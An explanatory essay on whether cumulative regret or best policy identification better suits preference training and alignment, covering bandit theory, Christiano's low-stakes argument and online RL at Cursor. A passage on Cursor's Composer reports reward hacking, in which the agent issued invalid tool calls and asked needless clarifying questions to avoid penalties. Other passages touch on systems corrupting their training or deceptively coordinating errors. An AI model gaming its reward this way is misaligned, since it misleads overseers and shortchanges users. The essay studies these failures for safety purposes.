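# Cumulative Regret or Best Policy Identification: Which Learning Objective Fits AI Alignment

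## Two ways to score a system that learns from feedback

Cumulative regret and best policy identification are two standards from learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data, for judging systems that learn by trial and feedback. Cumulative regret is the total a system loses while it learns, compared with acting optimally from the first round. Best policy identification excludes those losses and measures how reliably, and after how few trials, the system finds a good way of acting. Researchers developed both standards on problems much simpler than training language models, such as choosing among a few medical treatments. They matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI models behave as people intend, because a standard alignment method trains a model on human feedback.

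### Preference training as a learning problem

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. A model that can already answer questions produces several responses to the same prompt, and people compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. The first model then answers new prompts, and training shifts it towards responses that score well. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. When the gains level off, the resulting model is often the one that users get.

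*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process as a series of rounds. In each round, the model gives two responses to a prompt, a person picks one, and the learner updates on that choice. Real training often runs only a few rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies training over repeated batches, where the current model generates the responses for each new batch and the learner then updates both the reward estimate and the model.

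People's choices are noisy, so the theory needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, assigns each response a hidden reward that represents its quality. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $d$, a person prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is one half when $d = 0$ and about 73% when $d = 1$. Comparisons therefore provide information only about differences in reward, and adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the choice probabilities. It would not change regret either, because regret is also a difference in reward.

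### Bandits and longer problems

The simplest model of learning by trial is the bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner faces a fixed set of options, called arms. Each round it picks one and sees a random reward for that option only. An option's gap is how far its average reward falls below that of the best option. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation before choosing, and the best option may depend on that situation. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options to compare and finds out only which one won.

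In preference training, the prompt is the situation and the two responses are the duel, so Liu and colleagues treat it as a contextual dueling bandit. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the regret of a round is the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two responses shown. Regret is zero only when both responses are as good as the best one, so pairing a strong response with a weaker one adds regret even if the comparison is informative.

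A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is itself a policy, and *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) treats the pretrained model as a map from prompts to probabilities over responses. The value of such a policy is its average reward over the prompts it receives and the responses it generates.

In a multi-step decision process, called a Markov decision process, an action also affects which situation comes next. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) divides such a process into episodes of $H$ steps. At each step the learner observes a state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The value of a policy is now the expected sum of rewards over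 the episode. The definition of a gap also changes, because an action can yield a high immediate reward but lead to a bad state. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) compares the best value attainable from a state with the value of taking some other action first and acting optimally afterwards.

Standard RLHF has no such transitions. Lambert explains that the prompt comes from a dataset and the response does not determine the next prompt, so each episode is one prompt and one response. Lambert calls this structure "bandit-style". The multi-step model is a better fit for a conversation with several turns, or for an agent whose actions change the files or accounts it works with next.

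One more ingredient is peculiar to fine-tuning. The model starts out competent, and the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If training pushes too hard on the proxy, the model can find responses that score well and are no good, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore keep the trained policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training. They maximise

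$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is KL regularisation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they become more different, while $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The "best policy" is then the one that best balances reward against closeness to the reference, and this trade-off can also change how fast regret accumulates.

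### Cumulative regret and simple regret

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, set the two kinds of regret side by side. Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the best option, and $\mu_{I_t}$ that of the option the learner plays in round $t$. Cumulative regret after $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}).$$

Suppose the learner then has to recommend a single option, $J_n$. Simple regret is the shortfall of that recommendation:

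$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

Both formulas use average rewards, so a lucky draw from a bad option does not reduce either score.

Bubeck and colleagues explain the difference with two kinds of product test. In a trial on severely ill patients, the participants need a cure now, so every treatment counts and a wrong one does grave harm. A cosmetics company can compare several formulas of a cream, for instance by measuring skin moisture, before it sells any of them. Its losses during testing are irrelevant next to the quality of the cream it finally sells. Their original motivation was computer Go, where simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, so there was no reason to penalize the program for bad simulations.

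Medical examples can fall on either side of this contrast. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a monitored clinical trial as an example where regret during the experiment is of no concern, because staff watch the patients for adverse effects. Presumably the patients would still rather have the better drug. Which score applies therefore depends on who is harmed by a bad trial and how much of that harm the monitoring prevents.

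The score also affects which choices it makes sense to give a learner. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) separates learning from deployment (the use of the trained model for real work) and lets the learner choose both which prompts to ask people about and which responses to show them. Under cumulative regret, the freedom to choose prompts would be nearly meaningless, because the learner could keep its regret low by returning to prompts it already answers well.

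### An example with three responses

In this example, a single prompt has three possible responses, which satisfy people 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. The system runs for 100 rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, it shows one response per round and records whether that response satisfied the person. The gaps from the best response are 0, 0.1 and 0.7.

One learner plays the three responses 90, 5 and 5 times. Its cumulative regret is $5 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 0.7 = 4$. Another plays them 34, 33 and 33 times, and its regret is $33 \times 0.1 + 33 \times 0.7 = 26.4$. By this score the first learner did better, with less than a sixth of the regret.

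Now ask what each has learned about the top two responses. The standard error of the estimated difference between them, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{90} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{5}} \approx 0.18$$

for the first learner. The same calculation with 34 and 33 trials gives about 0.09 for the second. The true difference is 0.1, so the first learner's error is nearly twice the size of the thing it is trying to measure. The learner that lost less knows less about which response is best.

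Suppose both learners fixed their numbers of trials in advance and now recommend the response with the highest observed success rate. The second-best response succeeds in all five of the first learner's trials with probability $0.8^5$, about a third, and the learner then almost always recommends it. The evenly spread learner makes the same mistake about one time in ten.

| Trials of each response | Cumulative regret | Standard error, top two | Chance of a wrong recommendation | Expected simple regret |
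|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 4 | 0.18 | about 33% | about 0.033 |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 26.4 | 0.09 | about 10% | about 0.010 |

Bubeck and colleagues prove a general theorem behind this reversal: a tighter upper bound on cumulative regret implies a higher lower bound on simple regret. But losing more doesn't always teach a learner more. Of the 26.4 that the second learner lost, 23.1 came from trying the worst response 33 times, which was more than it needed to rule that response out. A learner that played the three responses 48, 47 and 5 times would lose only 8.2 and have a standard error of about 0.07 on the question that matters for the recommendation, lower than either of the other learners.

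### Identification with a stated confidence

A low simple regret means that the recommendation was good, but the learner may not be able to tell. Unlike best policy identification, simple regret does not require the algorithm to check its own performance against any prescribed level, which is why *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls it an "unverifiable" measure.

Best policy identification uses two numbers. The first, $\varepsilon$, is a tolerance, and a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's. The second, $\delta$, is the probability of failure that the user will accept. An algorithm has a sampling rule for choosing the next trial based on the results so far, a stopping rule for determining when there is enough evidence, and an output rule for choosing a policy from that evidence. It meets the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ standard if its output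 is $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The literature calls algorithms that meet this standard PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and those that stop sooner are better. Ménard and colleagues describe the learner in this setting as free to make mistakes while it explores.

The exact condition varies between papers. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds the probability that the algorithm stops and returns a policy outside the $\varepsilon$-optimal set, which an algorithm that never stopped would satisfy trivially. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016), which covers finding the single best option in a bandit, adds the requirement that the algorithm stop with probability one. It distinguishes this fixed-confidence problem from the fixed-budget problem,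 where the number of trials is given and the aim is to minimize the probability of error.

In the three-response example, whether the learners succeed depends almost entirely on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second-best response is acceptable, and both learners almost never fail. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, only the best response is acceptable, and neither learner meets the target with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to the whole learning procedure, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 means that at most one run in twenty ends with a policy that misses the target, not that one response in twenty is bad.

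### Worst-case and instance-dependent guarantees

An instance is one particular learning problem, with its own rewards, situations and probabilities. A worst-case guarantee holds with the same numbers for every instance in a class. Ménard and colleagues prove one for multi-step processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{S A H^3 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

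episodes, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance quadruples the bill, while cutting $\delta$ from one in ten to one in a thousand only triples it. Whether the best action stands out clearly or by a hair makes no difference to the formula.

An instance-dependent guarantee uses such features, and so is smaller on easy instances. Telling apart two options with a gap of $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ trials. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, extend this to many options by summing $1/\Delta^2$ over all of them, using the smallest gap for the best option. For the three responses the sum is $100 + 100 + 2$, or about 202. If the second response satisfied people only half the time, the sum would fall to about 15. These sums give only the order of magnitude of the number of trials, but their ratio gives a fair idea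 of how much easier the second problem is. The gaps are unknown when learning starts, so the learner cannot use them to calculate in advance how many trials it will need.

Garivier and Kaufmann prove a limit that no algorithm can beat if its guarantee is to hold on every instance with a single best option. The limit depends on a quantity they call the characteristic time of the problem, which depends on the average rewards of all the options together and in general has no simple formula.

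### The question for alignment

Preference training can resemble either of the product tests that Bubeck and colleagues describe. When a company pays annotators to compare responses before release, bad responses in training reach only people hired to judge them. When it collects comparisons from users, as Liu and colleagues note that ChatGPT does, each response also goes to someone who wanted an answer. Does aligning a model require limiting the total loss over the whole of learning, being certain of ending with a good policy, or some balance of the two? Perhaps neither score is enough when a single mistake cannot be undone. And if identification is the right aim, how far does a guarantee proved for one learning problem apply to the model that people actually use?

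## The case for cumulative regret: every response counts

Cumulative regret fits alignment best when a model keeps learning from its users, because a bad response then leaves a user worse off regardless of what the developer learns from it. Liu and colleagues treat this as one of two alignment scenarios; the other is training with paid annotators.

In the coding tool Cursor, for example, the Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect the data for the next update. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. A suggestion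 therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A rejected suggestion is useful training data, but it still counts as a loss because it interrupted somebody's work. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This arrangement has no final model. Each version serves users for a couple of hours before the next one replaces it, so a guarantee about any single version would cover very little of what users experience. Total regret over all versions is closer to what users care about.

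Some learning algorithms also have to start again with each new person. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutoring chatbot that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions and leaves. If the chatbot doesn't work out a student's taste until question 24, that student gets no benefit from what it learned, although later students with similar tastes might benefit.

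### Regret when people compare two responses

When a learner shows two responses and asks which is better, the loss could include both of them or only the better one. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, define both versions. For any response $b$, let $s(b)$ be the probability that a person prefers the best response to $b$, minus one half. If the learner shows $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round $t$, then

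$$\text{strong regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[s(a_t)+s(b_t)\big], \qquad \text{weak regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\{s(a_t),\,s(b_t)\}.$$

If response B's hidden reward is one unit below response A's and response C's is two units below A's, then under the Bradley-Terry assumption people prefer A to B about 73% of the time and A to C about 88% of the time. So $s(B)$ is 0.23 and $s(C)$ is 0.38.

| Responses shown | Strong regret | Weak regret | Does the choice teach the learner anything? |
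|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | No |
| A and B | 0.23 | 0 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.61 | 0.23 | Yes |

Liu and colleagues' regret fits the strong version because it averages the reward shortfalls of both responses. Theorists of online RLHF use both versions. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "average" regrets, which count the shortfalls of both policies in a comparison, from "max" regrets, which count the shortfall of only one.

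The choice between weak and strong regret depends on what people do with the worse option. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, suggest weak regret for a food delivery app, because a customer is satisfied as long as their favourite restaurant is on the list. They recommend strong regret for comparing search engines, where the results page mixes the output of two ranking algorithms and a bad ranker spoils part of the page. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) likewise favours counting regret for both options when the inferior one can have serious side effects, as in a clinical trial. A chatbot user who sees two answers is somewhere in between, able to ignore the worse answer but having to read both and perhaps not knowing which is worse. For alignment it seems safer to count regret for both, since somebody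 who reads two pieces of medical advice might follow the bad one.

The choice between weak and strong regret greatly affects what a learner can achieve. Under weak regret, a learner that has found the best response can keep showing it beside one challenger after another without adding any regret. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, works roughly like this, and its expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Under strong regret, every informative comparison adds regret, and in the worst case the total must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. In *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, Wang and Ding (2026) use the freedom that weak regret allows to identify the best option with a stated confidence while keeping weak regret bounded. So part of the supposed conflict between regret and identification comes from counting the second response toward regret.

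Puech and colleagues use strong regret but require the two answers to differ in style. Even a tutor that knew each student's tastes perfectly would then lose the gap between the best style and the second best on every question. These losses add up to a minimum regret that no learner can avoid. Regret above that minimum was 44–48% lower with Puech and colleagues' algorithm than with pairs chosen at random, on new topics and new students. A language model played the students, so the result is better evidence for the method than for any claim about real learners.

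### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Cumulative regret is a useful target only if learning can keep it small while the inputs keep changing, and if no single response can make it large. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out conditions for this in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes, for example, situations where a system could corrupt its own training or seize resources before retraining changed its behaviour.

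The formal version concerns a system that makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. The argument then uses two quantities:

- $\rho$ is the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs at the same step. It is the most harm that one bad decision can do, including its later consequences, provided that aligned decisions follow.
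- $k$ is the latency. The developer can train on all the data up to step $t$ before the system makes decision $t+k$, so a new fault can affect about $k$ decisions before retraining catches up.

The maximum loss in the meantime is $\rho k$. Christiano's target is a total utility over $T$ decisions within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would achieve, where the $O$ omits a factor independent of $T$. Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss this target allows per decision shrinks as the system keeps running.

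One answer can change what people ask for next, so it isn't obvious that the total loss is a sum of separate losses. Christiano deals with this by replacing the aligned model's decisions with the actual model's, one at a time. Suppose there are three decisions, and the total utility would be 100 if the aligned model made all of them. If the actual model makes the first and the aligned model the other two, the total is 98. If the actual model makes the first two, it is 97, and if it makes all three, 93. The total loss of 7 is then 2 + 1 + 4. Each term is the loss from one of the actual model's decisions, given the actual history before it and aligned decisions after it.

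In general, let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the output that the aligned model would have given at the same point. Then, in expectation,

$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The left side is the total loss. The sum equals it because $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$, so all the intermediate terms cancel. These two values are equal because both describe a history in which the actual model decides up to step $t$ and the aligned model decides from then on.

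Each bracket is now a loss at a single step, and online learning theory has bounds for sums of such losses. In online convex optimization, a learner repeatedly picks a point (here, the settings of a model's parameters), suffers a loss and adjusts. For convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, the standard bound on regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Some bounds for RLHF with a KL penalty grow only logarithmically. Christiano proposes getting the $\sqrt{T}$ bound with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which changes the parameters slightly at each step in the direction that reduces the loss on recent data.

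These bounds hold even when the losses follow no fixed pattern. In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026), an adversary chooses the whole sequence of losses before the first round, and the bound holds whatever it chooses. This is why Christiano can claim that continued retraining makes shifts in the inputs tolerable. If the users of a coding assistant switch to a new programming language, the assistant may do badly until retraining catches up. Those bad answers add to regret, but the bound on the total already includes them, even if the developer did not anticipate the new questions.

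### What the bound is worth in numbers

The natural comparison is with $\rho T$, the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. Christiano's target is a fraction $\rho k\sqrt{T}/\rho T = k/\sqrt{T}$ of that loss. If retraining lags $k = 1{,}000$ decisions behind and the system makes $T = 100$ million decisions, the fraction is 1,000/10,000, or 10%, which would be a poor result.

Convex theory gives a much better figure. Divide the decisions into blocks of $k$ and keep the model fixed within each block. There are $T/k$ blocks, each can lose at most $\rho k$, and the square-root bound applied to blocks gives

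$$\rho k\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

As a share of $\rho T$, this is $\sqrt{k/T}$, or about 0.3% in the same example. Work on delayed feedback supports the block figure. When feedback arrives $d$ rounds late, Ryabchenko and colleagues give $\sqrt{T(d+1)}$ as the best possible worst-case rate, which matches when $d+1=k$. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives essentially the same rate for a constant delay. Christiano worked through only the case $k=1$ and expected larger values to behave similarly, so his factor of $k$ is looser than necessary.

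The improvement requires each loss to be convex in the model's parameters, the parameters and the slopes of the losses to stay within fixed limits, and the benchmark to be one fixed model for the whole period. Ryabchenko and colleagues also assume the losses are fixed in advance, whereas a live assistant's answers influence what people ask next. The $O$ also leaves out a constant. If that constant is 10, the 0.3% becomes 3%, and for a model with billions of parameters the constant could be far larger.

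Cursor's Tab model illustrates the difference between the two formulas. At 400 million requests a day, it makes 25 to 33 million decisions during a latency of 1.5 to 2 hours.

| Case | $k$ | $T$ | $k/\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{k/T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller service | 1,000 | $10^6$ | 100% | 3% |
| The example above | 1,000 | $10^8$ | 10% | 0.3% |
| Cursor Tab over one year | about $3\times10^7$ | about $1.5\times10^{11}$ | about 7,700% | about 1.4% |

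The system can't lose more than 100% of what is at stake, so the first formula provides no guarantee for Tab, while the second provides a respectable one. The number of users cancels out of the second formula, because $k/T$ is the time between updates divided by the length of deployment. If a developer updates its model every three months, the second formula gives $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 50%, over a year. Jackson and colleagues write that most other providers release a new model to users only every few months. The low-stakes argument is therefore strong for systems that learn within hours, but very weak for the more usual release schedule unless deployment lasts for many years.

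### Convexity, the objective and the benchmark

Christiano admits that the square-root bound does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. He replies that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, the failure hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair benchmark is the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this is nearly all the regret argument needs. He calls the argument heuristic and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

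The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the guarantee. Low regret against the best learnable model has little value if that model is itself bad, or if it would have been better to leave the work to a human. It is also unclear whether networks can keep learning indefinitely. A known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys earlier skills. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about why AI models stop learning. The cure is presumably not yet standard practice, since people still have to argue for it.

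*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, offers some evidence from a second Cursor system, a coding agent that Cursor retrained on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, both small improvements. Cursor also tested every new version before release, because an update could make the model worse in unexpected ways. A team that could rely on a regret bound for each update would need such tests less.

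The same system also tests the assumption that the developer can compute the utilities $U_t$ exactly. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. The developers at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalized code it did not write. In both cases the recorded reward could improve while the service got worse. The developers corrected the first fault by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

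Neither fault seems to have done lasting damage, and Jackson and colleagues argue that each one "essentially becomes a bug report". This is what should happen when the stakes are low. But the second fault showed up in a statistic the team was watching. A fault that didn't show up this way could add to the loss at every step, and more retraining would not remove it. If the training signal is off by up to $\eta$ on the loss of each decision, the total loss can grow by $\eta T$, a constant share $\eta/\rho$ of everything at stake. An error of 1% would already exceed the 0.3% in the example.

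Christiano does not expect anyone to compute the true utilities, because whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge only years later. He therefore aims to match the aligned model only in subjective expectation, that is, given the uncertainty at the time, rather than on every possible course of events. He also thinks that finding a good enough objective is the main difficulty, and he designed the low-stakes setting to isolate it. The lack of a perfect objective therefore does not undermine his argument, but it is a decisive objection to citing the bound as evidence that a deployed model is aligned.

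A more technical problem is that ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed policy, while the telescoping sum requires a stricter comparison. In that sum, $y_t^*$ comes from the aligned counterpart of the model in use at step $t$, and this counterpart changes as the model does. Suppose the right answer to some question changes from yes to no halfway through the year. A policy that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and a learner that gives the same answers as this policy would have zero ordinary regret despite being wrong just as often.

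Christiano gives two answers. The first is that methods similar to the usual ones can bound regret against a transformed version of the learner's own model. One fixed rule turns the current model into its aligned counterpart, so the benchmark improves along with the learner. Alternatively, he would accept a bound against a single benchmark, the most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he expects this to be somewhat harder. He derives neither bound. The first answer seems better, because if a model has learned of a change from new data, its aligned counterpart could use the same information.

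### How much of alignment is low-stakes

Christiano divides alignment roughly into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, and starts with the first because he can define it precisely. He does not claim that real deployments meet the low-stakes condition. If one decision can do irreversible harm, $\rho$ may be as large as everything at stake, and the bound then rules nothing out. He also warns that low stakes do not make a system harmless, because even in a world where safeguards slow every large change, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

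Developers can, however, try to build a low-stakes setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that an internal research agent is safe, and adopts Christiano's $\rho$, $k$ and target. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, which limits how much harm the agent can do between resets. To supply the missing objective, two AI systems debate whether each of the agent's answers and actions is correct, and the developers retrain the agent on the outcomes every $k$ steps.

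Even here, good average performance is not quite enough. The agent's paper, which leaves the datacentre, matters more than any single step inside it, so Buhl and colleagues would use the paper only if it passed several separate debates. They also assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman and, pessimistically, that every remaining error does as much harm as it could, because a deceptive system might coordinate its few errors. They acknowledge that online training cannot keep the error rate acceptable in a high-stakes setting, because a handful of errors may do great harm before any retraining.

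## The case for best policy identification: only the final model counts

When paid annotators compare responses before a model's release, the main reason for counting regret disappears because annotators don't act on the answers they read. For example, an annotator who reads a wrong answer about a drug dose does not take the drug. A bad draft also costs no more to label than a good one, so it is worth showing whenever the learner can learn from the comparison. Violent or abusive drafts can distress annotators, but cumulative regret would measure that harm poorly because it also counts every answer that is merely dull.

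The supply of labels limits training in this setting. Lambert puts the cost of collecting preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. Zhao and Jun (2026) note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that in fields such as medical assistance, each label may require expert knowledge and careful judgment. Generating one more bad draft costs almost nothing by comparison. Users receive only the final model, so they gain nothing from a training process that produced good answers throughout but left the developer unsure which model to release.

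Liu and colleagues minimise cumulative regret when the feedback comes from live users. For paid annotation, they therefore aim instead for a well-aligned model at the lowest labelling cost, whatever the quality of the responses compared. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* that identification also fits the way people evaluate AI systems, which is usually by the finished product. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, likewise scores only the response that a learned reward ranks highest, not the randomised responses used to gather feedback.

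### Choosing which comparisons to pay for

Liu and colleagues found that showing annotators whichever pair of responses the learner is least sure about was not the best way to identify a good model, although it might seem so when bad drafts carry no penalty.

Their learner uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true. Here the hypotheses are reward models that differ mainly where data is scarce. The learner draws one and takes the response it scores highest as the first response. How it chooses the second depends on the objective. For live users, it keeps drawing reward models until one scores a different response highest, so both responses have a fair chance of being the best. For annotators, it takes the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, measured by how much the reward models disagree about the likely winner.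 Pure uncertainty-seeking, by contrast, selects both responses for maximum disagreement and ignores how good they are likely to be.

| Responses shown | Quality of responses during training | Improvement of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Two likely winners | Best | Slowest |
| A likely winner and an informative rival | Middle | Fastest |
| The most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

The rule that was best for users during training produced the worst final model, which supports the claim that the two objectives call for different methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing two similarly good responses leads to less exploration and gives the language model a weaker training signal. Pure uncertainty-seeking probably did worse than the mixed rule because it uses labels to find out which of two poor responses is better.

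This evidence is limited to the task of writing short summaries, with a reward model used in place of the annotators. Liu and colleagues also set no tolerance $\varepsilon$ or failure probability $\delta$. They measured the current model's average performance, which is closer to simple regret than to identification with a stated confidence.

Zhao and Jun have a different objection to labeling the pairs with the most uncertain estimates. Suppose a learner estimates that response A is better than response B by 3 units of reward, give or take 2, and that C is better than D by 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but A is better anywhere in the range from 1 to 5, so another label on that pair would be wasted. The labels should go to C and D, because that range runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and either response could be better. Zhao and Jun build an algorithm on this idea and prove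 an instance-dependent bound on the number of labels it needs.

Their target is stricter than finding the best response, because they want the learner to order every pair correctly. A reward model that always picks the best response may still confuse second place with third. Such mistakes are irrelevant if the reward model only selects the best of several finished responses, but they matter a good deal if it is used to train a language model, whose early responses may all be mediocre.

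Identification also lets the learner choose the prompts. A developer could ask annotators about rare medical questions far more often than users will, if those answers reveal more about what people want. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* proves that, on some problems, choosing the situations as well as the actions reduces the bound on simple regret by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward. That bound falls with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same quality would take up to $d$ times fewer labels. With 100 features, the reduction would be at most a hundredfold, and on other problems there is none. The method also requires at least a good estimate of how often each kind of prompt will occur in deployment.

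### BSAD: from the last decision to the first

For tasks with several steps, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, present Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), an algorithm that meets the formal standard of identification. BSAD learns directly from people's comparisons, without fitting a reward model, but it requires that a single policy be best from every state at every step. Without some condition like this, a learner might have to try every possible sequence of actions.

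Suppose a coding agent decides which file to open, then what to change in it, then how to test the change. BSAD starts with the last decision and finds the best test for each situation the agent could be in by then. It then goes back to the second decision and tries different changes, following each with the test it has already found to be best. Finally, it turns to the choice of file. This order makes the comparisons fair because all the later decisions are already optimal, so if one change leads to better results than another, the change itself is responsible. An algorithm that worked forwards could reject a good change because a bad test came after it.

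BSAD finds the best action in each situation through duels between actions. It estimates how often each action beats each of the others, with a margin of error. It chooses a favourite that could still be the best action, meaning that none of its win rates is clearly below one half. It then chooses as challenger the action with the highest plausible win rate against the favourite. It runs $M$ episodes with each and asks a person which batch turned out better on average.

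The agent can't start in the middle of a task, so it also has to reach the situations under study. An agent that always chose sensibly would rarely see a situation that only an unusual choice of file leads to, and its search would stall. In the steps before the one it is studying, BSAD therefore ignores the quality of the results and steers towards situations it has seen less often, so it visits each situation roughly in proportion to the highest probability any policy has of reaching it.

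BSAD stops the duels in a situation when one action's win rate against every rival exceeds one half by at least the margin of error. Once it has done this for every situation at a step, it moves back to the previous step, and after the earliest step it outputs the policy. It therefore finishes easy problems sooner than hard ones. Two equally good actions would duel forever, which Zhang and colleagues would prevent by giving the algorithm the smallest gap in value it has to detect.

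### What determines the number of episodes

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BSAD finishes within

$$K = \tilde{O}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{S A^3 h^2 M \log(1/\delta)}{\min_{s,a}\,\max_{\pi}\,[\bar{\Delta}_h(s,a)\, p_h^{\pi}(s)]^2}\right)$$

episodes and returns the best policy. The tilde means that the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Factor | Where it comes from |
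|---|---|
| $S$ | The number of states at which the algorithm has to find the best action |
| $A^3$ | The number of actions: $A^2$ from the duels and one more $A$ from exploration |
| $h^2$ | The difficulty of steering towards states at step $h$ |
| $M$ | The number of episodes in each batch |
| $\log(1/\delta)$ | The required confidence |
| $\bar{\Delta}_h(s,a)$ | How far the best action's chance of winning a batch comparison with action $a$ exceeds one half |
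| $p_h^{\pi}(s)$ | The probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ |

The paper's abstract gives a shorter form, $c\,S A^3 H^3 M \log(1/\delta)$. The two forms agree because the sum of $h^2$ over $H$ steps is about $H^3/3$, and the constant $c$ stands for the squared gap and visiting probability in the denominator. Both strongly affect the bound. If even the policy most likely to reach a state does so only one time in ten, that state can multiply the bound by 100.

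This bound is on the number of episodes, not labels. BSAD uses one label per $2M$ episodes, so it needs at most $K/2M$ labels, and a larger batch doesn't by itself increase that number. But someone has to read all $2M$ episodes before giving each label, so the amount of reading stays the same.

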